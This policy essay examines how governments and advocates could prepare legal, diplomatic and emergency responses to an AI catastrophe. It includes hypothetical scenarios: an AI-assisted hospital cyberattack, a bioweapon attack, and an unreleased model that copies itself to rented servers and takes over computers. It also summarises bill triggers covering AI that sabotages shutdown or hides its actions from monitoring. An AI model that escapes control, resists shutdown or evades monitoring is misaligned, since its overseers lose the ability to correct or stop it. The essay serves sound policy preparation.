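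China's advantage in the later phases is its regulators' authority. They can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service, and separate cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident. American AI rules allow at least a day. But a strict deadline helps only if officials pass on bad news, and Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in 2003.

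Each government would therefore struggle with a different part of the response. The United States has the leading developers and a testing institute, but its government would have to argue about its legal power to act. China could act faster, though perhaps on poor information. The EU has binding reporting duties and a regulator able to enforce them, but its procedures are slow for an attack that lasts four days. The United Kingdom has a general emergency law and an experienced AI institute but limited power over models that run abroad.

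### Would the US-China incident channel work?

American officials would want China to disconnect the hijacked computers and save their data. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to build a line for such requests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

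On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to compare methods for testing models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff their alert channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

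Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this.

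Specialists whom VOA interviewed about the channel described the incidents it might handle. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, thought likely triggers would include an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

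Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the US government might have no information to share. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers, so the first official warning about the hospital attack might come from California's state government. A reporting law passed through gradual regulation would therefore make the channel more useful than another summit statement would.

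Even with good information, a call between American and Chinese officials would be awkward. To ask for help with particular computers, the Americans would have to disclose how they found them, which might reveal how well they can see into Chinese networks. The Chinese would have to decide whether the request was genuine or an attempt to learn about their defences. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

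Another danger is that the other government doesn't answer. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Using a hotline routinely may help, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". Washington and Moscow, for instance, send regular test messages on the hotline they opened in 1963.

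The two governments could start with a standard message giving the time, the affected systems, the suspected model, what the sender has already done and what help it wants. The notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl similarly lists what a warning about a nuclear accident should contain. Neither side would have to share a model's technical secrets, and the sender could say that it doesn't yet know who is responsible. Chris McGuire, who wrote the essay on the coming AI backlash, doubts that the two governments can do much more together for now, but he thinks talks could still help each side understand the risks.

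### Who decides that the emergency is over?

By Friday the attackers have lost their accounts and the hospitals are restoring records from backups. The hospitals need to rebuild their systems from clean copies, because an agent may have left a way back in. They may also need money. After a ransomware attack on the payments company Change Healthcare in February 2024, federal health officials advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals, clinics and doctors who could not bill normally.

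If officials suspend the model, someone must decide when it can return. The developer will want it back quickly, while an official who approved the suspension may fear being blamed for a second attack. Writing the conditions for release into the original order would help. For example, the order could keep the model suspended until the developer has blocked the method the attackers used and an AI security institute has tried the attack again and failed.

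A government would also need a body to establish what happened. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board might have done this. It brought together officials and private experts to investigate major hacks from 2022, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board is a sturdier model for an AI investigator because Congress made it independent of the agencies that regulate transport. Lawyers also cannot use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. With similar protection, the developer's engineers could explain on Friday what their monitoring software flagged on Sunday night and why nobody acted on it until morning.

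## What should a plan for the policy after a catastrophe contain?

After the hospital attack ends, legislators have less than three weeks to decide what to change. A helpful plan contains a diagnosis that fits several kinds of disaster, a short legal text, a named authority to carry it out, a budget, a coalition, and a date for review or expiry.

The diagnosis matters because people will explain the sixty deaths in different ways. They may blame the hospitals for spending too little on security, the police for letting a known gang operate, or one developer for ignoring its own alarms on a Sunday night. They may also blame the fact that developers can sell powerful models before anyone outside the company has checked them. Legislators could also propose a bill based on this last explanation after a biological attack, whereas a bill on hospital security fits only this disaster. But a broad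 diagnosis can be wrong. If independent testers had already examined the model and found nothing, requiring testing would not have saved anyone, and reporters would soon point this out.

gabsherm advises advocates to circulate their definition of the problem before a crisis, so that industry talking points and simplified news stories don't fill the gap. Research on television news suggests why this could matter. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw a story about one poor person tended to blame poor people for poverty. Viewers who saw a story about poverty as a national trend were more likely to blame society or the government. Stories about one careless company may likewise leave people with no reason to want a new law.

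The legal text should be short enough to anchor a negotiation, in gabsherm's view, and credible enough to survive technical scrutiny. Its author also has to decide what to forbid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts prohibitions by their target:

- A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, whatever people use it for, so officials have to test systems in advance.
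- A use prohibition covers a particular application, so officials have to police conduct.
- An outcome prohibition covers a harmful result regardless of design or intent, and relies on incident reports and liability.

For the hospital attack, these might be a ban on releasing any model that can break into a hospital network unaided, a ban on using AI to attack hospitals, and a penalty for developers whose models contribute to mass casualties. The ban on use would add little, since breaking into hospital computers is already a crime. The penalty would cover the most disasters because it doesn't depend on how people died, but it would apply only after the deaths had happened. A plan could therefore put the penalty in the statute and let an agency update a list of forbidden capabilities.

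A plan also needs someone to carry it out. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments assign a lead institution to each kind of AI crisis in advance, and where possible a particular office within it. Instructions can go unused if nobody is committed to carrying them out, as happened in early 2020 with the National Security Council's 69-page pandemic playbook, according to KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020). The White House later called the playbook insufficient, as Lucas reported in *White House Challenges Left’s Pandemic Playbook Narrative* (2020).

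The lead institution will also need money for testers and investigators. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee approves it, so whoever drafts a reserve bill should commission an independent estimate.

A coalition takes longer to assemble. The AI Kill Switch Act started with a sponsor from each party and support from several technology and AI safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. After the hospital attack, a statement from nurses, insurers or hospitals would probably impress more legislators, but such groups take months to recruit and may want changes to the text. Companies will already have lobbyists in place, since gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

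An expiry date can win over legislators who distrust a law written in three weeks, but it can also end a good law when nobody is paying attention. One compromise is to let emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Ordinary duties, such as incident reporting, would stay in force, with a public review after two years.

### Which legal form should it take?

The same policy could wait as a model bill, a dormant power in an existing law, a draft executive order or a treaty text.

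| Form | Needed before the disaster | Needed afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill held in reserve | A draft, a cost estimate and sponsors | Every ordinary vote | Legislators may rewrite or ignore it |
| Law with a trigger | A majority in ordinary times | An official's finding that the event meets the trigger | The trigger may not match the event |
| Draft executive order | A draft and access to the president's staff | One signature | It can use only existing powers, and the next president can revoke it |
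| Treaty text | A draft and informal talks between governments | Signature and ratification by each government | Slow to adopt and hard to enforce |

A model bill is the easiest of these to prepare because nobody has to vote on it until a disaster has raised support. It still needs upkeep, because bills before Congress lapse when that Congress ends. Unless the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act pass by early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

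The AI Kill Switch Act is also the nearest American example of a law with a trigger. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that the act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain, from the start, the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability only after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says this would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. It would also include unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by disabling one capability. Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident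 sparks bipartisan bill* notes that a company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

Such a law would give officials their power in the first hour, without waiting for a vote. Lieu argued that they need this kind of law because the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to restrict Anthropic's models. But the sponsors of a trigger law have to win a majority before a disaster has increased support for it, and they have to guess what the disaster will look like. The hospital attack's sixty deaths are well above the bill's threshold of ten, but as under SB 53, the attack might not count if a gang directed the model throughout.

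An executive order is the quickest option to adopt, but it cannot create crimes or provide new money. It suits the first days, when officials mostly need to coordinate and preserve evidence. A reserve bill suits the following weeks. Trigger laws are worth the political effort mainly for powers that officials would need within hours, such as the power to stop an AI system.

### What would make a treaty text usable?

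People have already drafted several AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a certain computing threshold only under strict oversight, and an international network of AI security institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable.

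The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until development could continue without such risks. Scher and colleagues concede that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

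Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement:

- **A fixed core.** Governments agree in advance on its scope, main obligations, wording and means of implementation, and in general terms on how to handle violations.
- **Modular parts.** Negotiators can choose the sectors, institutions and companies that match the crisis, and amend the agreement later.
- **Existing enforcement.** Governments can use bodies and procedures that they already have, with or without new ones.

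After the hospital attack, the core of an agreement might be a duty to warn other countries and preserve evidence. Negotiators could then add a module on cyberattacks and leave the one on biological weapons for later.

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments can do much of this without signing anything, leaving arguments over enforcement, costs and sovereignty until later. That makes it easier to start, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for the crisis. Even the core would be hard to settle, since Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that governments cannot agree on binding rules today. Governments would be more likely to agree on a modest core than on a worldwide halt.

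MIRI's agreement would be hard to adopt quickly. It runs to more than fifty pages with its appendices, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that governments would probably spread the contents over several treaties. The text is still useful as a source of clauses. MIRI reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked what specific legislation would help.

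Existing institutions can prepare their own protocols where governments cannot agree. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. They also want governments to agree on red lines, or risks they all consider unacceptable. Crossing a red line would activate a protocol, such as a duty to report a threat involving AI-designed biological weapons.

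### Who says what happened?

Governments are unlikely to adopt a treaty if they disagree about what caused the disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend joint attribution, in which several countries share intelligence, investigate together and announce their findings. They cite a 2024 case in which Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat. Before a formal finding is ready, informal contacts among AI security institutes, intelligence agencies and news organisations could support a rough public account. An international body, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, could later audit the safeguards that failed.

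They also want leaders to present an AI crisis as a shared international threat. This may be hard to combine with joint attribution. Blaming Russia united allies against a culprit, whereas describing a shared threat is supposed to give rivals a reason to cooperate. In the hospital case, where some of the attackers' agents were running on hijacked computers in China, a joint American and Chinese statement might have to stick to technical facts, such as how the agents spread, without saying who was to blame.

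Early accusations can also be wrong. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI publicly pursued the wrong man and did not close the case until 2010. AI policy advocates will be tempted to treat the first report of a disaster as proof of their long-standing warnings. A prepared statement can guard against this by listing what investigators don't yet know and asking only for steps that make sense under several explanations. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest practising public framing in tabletop exercises, alongside the technical and diplomatic decisions.

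### What should advocates do beforehand?

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on influencing policy through crises, says that outsiders can schedule meetings with congressional staff without deep credentials. Winning the staff's trust takes longer. gabsherm says that members of Congress tend to take cues from trusted people close to them, often their own staff, before they turn to outside experts. Staff listen first to groups they have known for years. An advocacy group should aim to be one that a committee's staff call when they need draft text or someone to serve on a commission.

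gabsherm also recommends circulating proposals widely in advance, so that officials think of them when the problem becomes urgent. This gives opponents more time to find weaknesses. But their objections are easier to deal with in a quiet year than in the week of a vote.

Some AI policy advocates tell their colleagues to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world and nobody has time to think. They want every organisation in the field to keep a runbook for the one to three crises it considers most likely, with specific tasks, and to update it twice a year. For the first three days, a runbook might settle:

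- who writes the public explanation and who approves it;
- who briefs which legislators and officials;
- which independent experts will answer reporters' questions;
- which proposal the organisation will push, and which bad ones it will oppose.

The list also helps an organisation find gaps in its current work. If the runbook assigns someone to phone a committee's chief of staff on the first morning, that person should meet the chief of staff this year.

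There is a little evidence that this kind of planning helps. Some advocates who had done it reportedly found it very useful when they responded to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. But this account is secondhand and based on their own impressions, and neither of the bills introduced in the House that week has passed. It suggests that a runbook can make a busy week more manageable, but doesn't show that it can change a law.

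The organisation also has to decide when to start using its runbook. If it declares an emergency over an event that turns out to be minor, it damages its own credibility and that of other advocates. Fear of this will probably make most organisations wait too long. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as ten deaths plus a public statement from an AI security institute that a model was involved.

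### An illustration: a biological attack

This invented case shows how the parts of a plan fit together and is not a forecast. A man with some laboratory training uses a commercial AI model to help him produce a pathogen, which he releases at an American airport. Two weeks later, when 200 of an eventual 900 people have died, police find his conversations with the model on a laptop. The timeline for AI policy starts that day, because until then nobody knew that AI was involved.

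Doctors and health officials are already handling the emergency response, which includes identifying the disease, treating patients and tracing their contacts. The people planning the policy response should not interfere with that work.

In the first three days, advocates send a one-page note to the staff they already know, explaining that the man used an AI model and that nobody yet knows how much it helped him. They avoid calling for a permanent law because campaigners have lost credibility before by overstating biological risk. Inside government, CAISI begins testing what the model adds to an ordinary internet search and a textbook.

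The measure for this stage is a two-page executive order. It directs federal agencies to preserve their evidence, puts the health department and CAISI jointly in charge of the policy response, and gives an independent inquiry three weeks to produce interim findings. It also includes a request that all leading developers tighten their biological safeguards for 30 days. Compliance is voluntary because an order alone might not be able to compel them.

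**The first month.** CAISI and the inquiry report their early findings, and committees hold hearings. The sponsors introduce a reserve bill of about ten pages, with doctors and some DNA suppliers standing beside them. It has five provisions:

- Companies that sell synthetic DNA must check both their orders and their customers.
- Developers of the most capable models must test them for biological misuse before release and let CAISI check the results.
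- Developers must report serious attempts at biological misuse within 72 hours.
- The health department and CAISI receive money for this work, including the development of vaccines and treatments.
- The health secretary may temporarily halt sales of particular DNA sequences, a power that expires after two years.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also recommends funding medical defences against biological threats that AI makes possible. This funding would be useful even if the model turned out to have played only a small part in the catastrophe. In that case the sponsors could remove the testing requirement and keep the rest, which is easier if each provision works without the others.

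Judging how much the model contributed could be the hardest task of the month. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a non-expert build a weapon. He suggests identifying what evidence would persuade policymakers, then designing tests to provide it. One example is a randomised trial that compares what non-experts can do with and without a model, presumably on harmless substitutes. Nobody could organise one in three weeks, so researchers would have to run such trials before a disaster.

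In the first year, the inquiry publishes its final report, and agencies turn the statute into detailed rules. If the report shows that the developer's own tests missed the danger, the sponsors propose a second law requiring independent audits of the most capable models. Diplomats propose an international agreement centered on a duty to warn other countries, with a module on checking DNA orders.

Enforcement would be difficult because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since the 1970s, has no inspectors. The agreement would probably have to rely on national regulators to check DNA suppliers and on the World Health Organization to receive warnings about outbreaks. Legislators would hold their first public review of the new law at the end of the year.

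### What if the cause were loss of control?

Suppose instead that a company is using an unreleased model for its own research. The model copies itself to rented servers and takes over other computers to gain more processing power. Payment systems fail for several days, at a cost of $3 billion. No user asked for any of this. The biological plan now fits only in part:

| Measure in the plan | Does it fit loss of control? |
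|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | Yes, but cloud companies must take part |
| Independent inquiry | Yes |
| Joint lead for the health department and CAISI | CAISI fits, but needs a cybersecurity agency as its partner |
| Checks on DNA orders, and the power to halt sales | No |
| Vaccines and treatments | No |
| Tests before release | No, because the developer had not released the model |
| Reports of misuse within 72 hours | Only if the duty also covers accidents and internal use |
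| Independent audits | Yes, if they cover models in internal use |
| International duty to warn | Yes |

The remaining measures mostly concern who investigates, who is in charge and who informs whom. The plan does not cover how developers should contain models that they use internally, or whether cloud companies must know who is renting their servers.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in either case. The biological attacker's model did what its user asked, so its conduct was probably not unintended. In the second case the model escaped, but the bill doesn't cover systems a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend internal use would fit better, although officials would still have to find the copies of the model.

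Mengesha and colleagues tried to make this kind of comparison systematic. They compiled 28 scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To avoid choosing only familiar cases, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human approved the decisive action. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

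The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the prioritisation rules tested. In biological and cyber scenarios, a government could rely partly on existing institutions. In loss-of-control scenarios, it might need up to 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If this is right, a country that prepares only for biological attacks will be least ready for a loss of control, where it has the fewest institutions to rely on.

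The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, with at most two for each ability, and they treat the exact rankings as tentative. They also studied emergency response more than legislation. But they found about as much variation within each type of threat as between types, so a bill written for one type of threat may not fit a particular incident. If the biological attacker had used a model that anyone could download, for example, tests on future models would do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

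### How specific should a plan be?

A plan has to be specific enough for officials to use, but a more specific plan is less likely to fit the event that happens. This is probably the hardest problem in designing one. A bill on DNA orders could be ready to sign but irrelevant to the disaster. A bill that tells officials to "address serious AI risks" would fit every disaster, but companies and courts would not know what it required.

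A set of scenarios can also mislead planners. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government adopted for emergency planning in the mid-2000s, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed, and that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

Triggers raise the same difficulty. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act for counting infringements of fundamental-rights obligations as serious incidents. Before anyone could use this as a trigger, they would have to identify all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in a developer's data. California's SB 53 has clear numbers, but they are so high that a breach harming 10,000 people psychologically could fall below them. The paper prefers the approach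 of DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which sets measurable limits for several kinds of harm:

- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- more than 24 hours of disruption;
- at least two EU countries affected;
- more than €100,000 in financial losses.

An AI law could set lower thresholds for milder responses, requiring a report at one level and allowing an emergency order only at a much higher one. Officials would then know how to respond to a moderate incident without treating it as a catastrophe.

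Technical thresholds become outdated especially fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training computation, with a set value. Companies can easily tell whether they are above the value, but it may soon be out of date. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty with a threshold of 10^21 operations, which is about a three-hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and a hundred-thousandth of the figure in SB 53. Other draft agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds as high as 10^25.

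The quantity that a threshold measures can also become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds miss abilities that a model gains at inference, when it uses extra computation to work on an answer. A model below the threshold could therefore be more dangerous than one above it. The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose development would require more than $100 million of computation at current cloud prices. As those prices fall, the law could stop covering equally powerful models.

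Even ordinary terms in a policy can become outdated. The EU's drafters wrote rules for AI "models", which was reasonable at the time, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this choice is becoming a liability because systems and agents built from models may now be larger sources of risk.

The usual way to keep the text current is to put the purpose, powers and safeguards in the main text and the technical numbers in an annex that an agency can change. The EU AI Act already lets officials revise its computing threshold. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold, and other researchers have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. But this approach gives officials more discretion. They may set the numbers too loosely under pressure from companies, or take years to set them at all,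 as happened with the reporting law after SolarWinds. A sensible compromise is to write starting values into the law, so that it works from the first day, and let the agency change them after publishing its reasons.

A reserve bill needs similar care before anyone introduces it. Its owner should review it on fixed dates and after each important model release or AI incident. It also helps to show the draft to lawyers who have never seen it, describe a disaster its author did not have in mind, and ask which clauses would apply. In July 2026, such a test would have shown the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act that their bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach.

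## Is planning for a catastrophe neglected?

Some of it is, though less than people in the field often say, and the gaps in emergency response differ from the gaps in law and diplomacy. People who call the subject neglected can mean any of three things:

- Few people and little money go into it.
- Little good work exists.
- Another month of work would do more good here than anywhere else.

Calling catastrophe planning neglected helps people decide where to work only if it means that another month of planning would be especially useful. Low spending doesn't prove that, because some tasks need very little. Once five people have written a sound treaty text, a sixth may have little to add. A shortage of good work doesn't prove it either, since funders may have stayed away because nothing they could fund would change what a minister does in a crisis.

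### Do existing rules cover a crisis?

In spring 2026 an analyst compared 21 AI governance instruments with 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the EU AI Act, the NIST risk framework, international declarations and the leading developers' own safety policies. Each of the 609 pairings received a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The instrument does not mention the risk |
| 1 | It mentions the risk only in a preamble or a list of principles |
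| 2 | It contains specific requirements or recommended practices |
| 3 | It also has audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body behind them |

The average was 0.64. Crisis coordination was one of eleven kinds of risk that scored close to zero across all 21 instruments.

One person chose the instruments and scored them, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The general result is plausible, but it isn't specific to crises. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight domains, 58% of the scores were zero and only 2% reached three, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. By this measure, gradual regulation has large gaps too. The method also records only what the instruments require, so it would miss a drill, a draft bill or a research project.

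The emptiest parts of the grid aren't necessarily where new work would have the highest return, although the analyst concluded that they are. A risk may be missing from the 21 instruments because another law deals with it, or because nobody knows what rule would help.

Mengesha read developers' safety policies more closely, but did not score them or cover every company. Besides the lack of plans for a shared crisis, Mengesha found gaps where different types of danger overlap. For example, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no triggers or response protocols for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

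People in the field disagree about what is missing. In April 2026 a student who had interviewed AI safety researchers wrote in The Progressive that there was no proposed legislation for the moment a crisis hits, and called for laws "on the shelf". gabsherm thinks such drafts exist and credits them to several research and advocacy groups, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Life Institute and RAND. gabsherm thinks a narrower question is neglected, which is how advocates can get officials to listen to them when a crisis comes, and says very little has been written about it, even outside AI.

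On federal law, gabsherm's account has proved more accurate. Three months after the student's column, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were before the House.

### Why companies prepare too little

Mengesha considers readiness for a shared crisis a public good, since the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

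Managers have other reasons to avoid publishing detailed commitments. Doing so would leave them less room to bargain with regulators and limit what they can do under pressure from competitors. Warning thresholds are also hard to set, because false alarms damage the credibility of thresholds that are too sensitive, while lax ones let harm build up unnoticed. Collecting the data also requires continued funding. Mengesha argues that when money runs short, monitoring shrinks to an occasional check that gives no useful warning, which makes the next request for money harder to justify.

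Mengesha argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail, so some additional effort may do more good in response than in prevention. Mengesha does not conclude that prevention has had too much attention, and accepts that it still matters most for risks to human survival.

The theory also suggests that companies will prepare quite well for the parts of a crisis that threaten them directly, and they seem to be doing so. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

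According to Curi, the executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. They spent much of their effort educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. These private exercises help a company protect itself, but they do not help a hospital or a cloud provider that needs to know what the company will do.

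### Why elected governments prepare too little

Politicians have a different problem, which is that voters don't reward preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It tests whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more in the previous three years, after allowing for each county's usual leanings and national trends.

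Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Voters responded to payments that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not to collective help such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within a single presidential term.

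Federal spending largely fit these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage the preparedness money had prevented. Counties' damage fell by about 0.105% for each 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1% increase in spending, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage, which is $7.37 for every dollar spent. Because flood defences keep working for years, Healy and Malhotra also counted the damage prevented in later cycles, with deductions for interest and wear. This raised the total to about $15 per dollar.

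The $15 figure is not a good estimate of the return on writing AI crisis plans. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that it is an average, and that the next project would probably return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. More importantly, the benefit came mainly from work that prevents damage, such as flood control. They found that spending on better response, including firefighter training and contingency planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, had no significant effect on damage. Their data covered only property and crops, so it would not include lives saved by a well-trained crew. Still, flood control is more like a safety rule that prevents the hospital attack than a runbook for responding to it, so the figure supports gradual regulation at least as well as it supports crisis preparation.

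The findings on votes apply to both strategies, because nobody sees the attack that a safety rule prevented. A reserve bill has the advantage that it costs only a few salaries and doesn't need a line in the federal budget, so a legislator can have one written without asking taxpayers for money. But the legislator will get little credit for it until the disaster happens.

A disaster can temporarily change what voters want. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would not directly protect the county. In New Orleans, interest faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two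 surveys used different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller. Still, people who want money for preparedness may have only a year or two after a disaster to get it.

Voters may give more credit for preparation they can see. In the late 1990s FEMA, the US disaster agency, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote changed 1.9 points more favourably in those counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, since the counties may have differed in other ways. If the grants did cause the difference, a mayor might get more credit for running a public exercise with local hospitals than a federal agency gets for a plan the public hasn't seen.

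### Who is working on it?

By late 2026 a fair number of organisations had done something on AI crises. The main examples, grouped by task, are these:

| Task | Who | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | CISA | June 2024 to January 2025 | Two exercises and a playbook on sharing information |
| | RAND | 2025 | A crisis exercise and a response framework for loss of control |
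| | Chinese government and standards bodies | February and September 2025 | A national emergency plan that includes AI, and guidelines for generative AI |
| | Coalition for Secure AI | Autumn 2025 | A framework for organisations responding to AI incidents |
| | Super Intelligence Force | From October 2026 | A 120-day assessment of AI's risks and opportunities |
| Post-crisis law | Members of the House | July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
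| | Anthropic | By December 2026 | A draft federal bill |
| International agreements | MIRI | 2025 | A draft treaty halting dangerous AI development |
| | Chatham House | March 2026 | Requirements for an off-the-shelf agreement |
| | United States and China | September 2026 | An agreement to open a channel for AI incidents |

The list is surely incomplete, and some entries only partly concern crises. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, is mostly an ordinary regulatory bill with an emergency power. No reliable public total exists for the staff or money behind this work. A few of the projects may have taken a handful of people several months, while the Chinese emergency system employs officials across the country who spend most of their time on floods and earthquakes. It is therefore plausible but unproven that spending is low.

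Government interest also grew during the autumn. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reported for a fire service audience that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, had tested four major chatbots. All four generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. A senator plans a hearing in January, which could lead to money or training for fire and ambulance crews, who would be among the first to arrive at such an attack, or only to criticism of the chatbots' makers.

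### Is gradual regulation short of people too?

Crisis preparation might look neglected only because everyone who wants AI governed well is short of staff. The most common figure in this argument is gabsherm's "more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists". The number appears in a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, but not all of those lobbyists work full-time against AI rules.

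*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found 3,570 people who had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, about 26% of all federal lobbyists. The disclosure forms have no category for AI, so clients mention it in a free-text box under headings such as tax or defence. A single mention is enough for a lobbyist to be counted, and the same people lobby on many other issues. But a search for specific phrases also misses lobbyists who describe data-centre work as "energy infrastructure".

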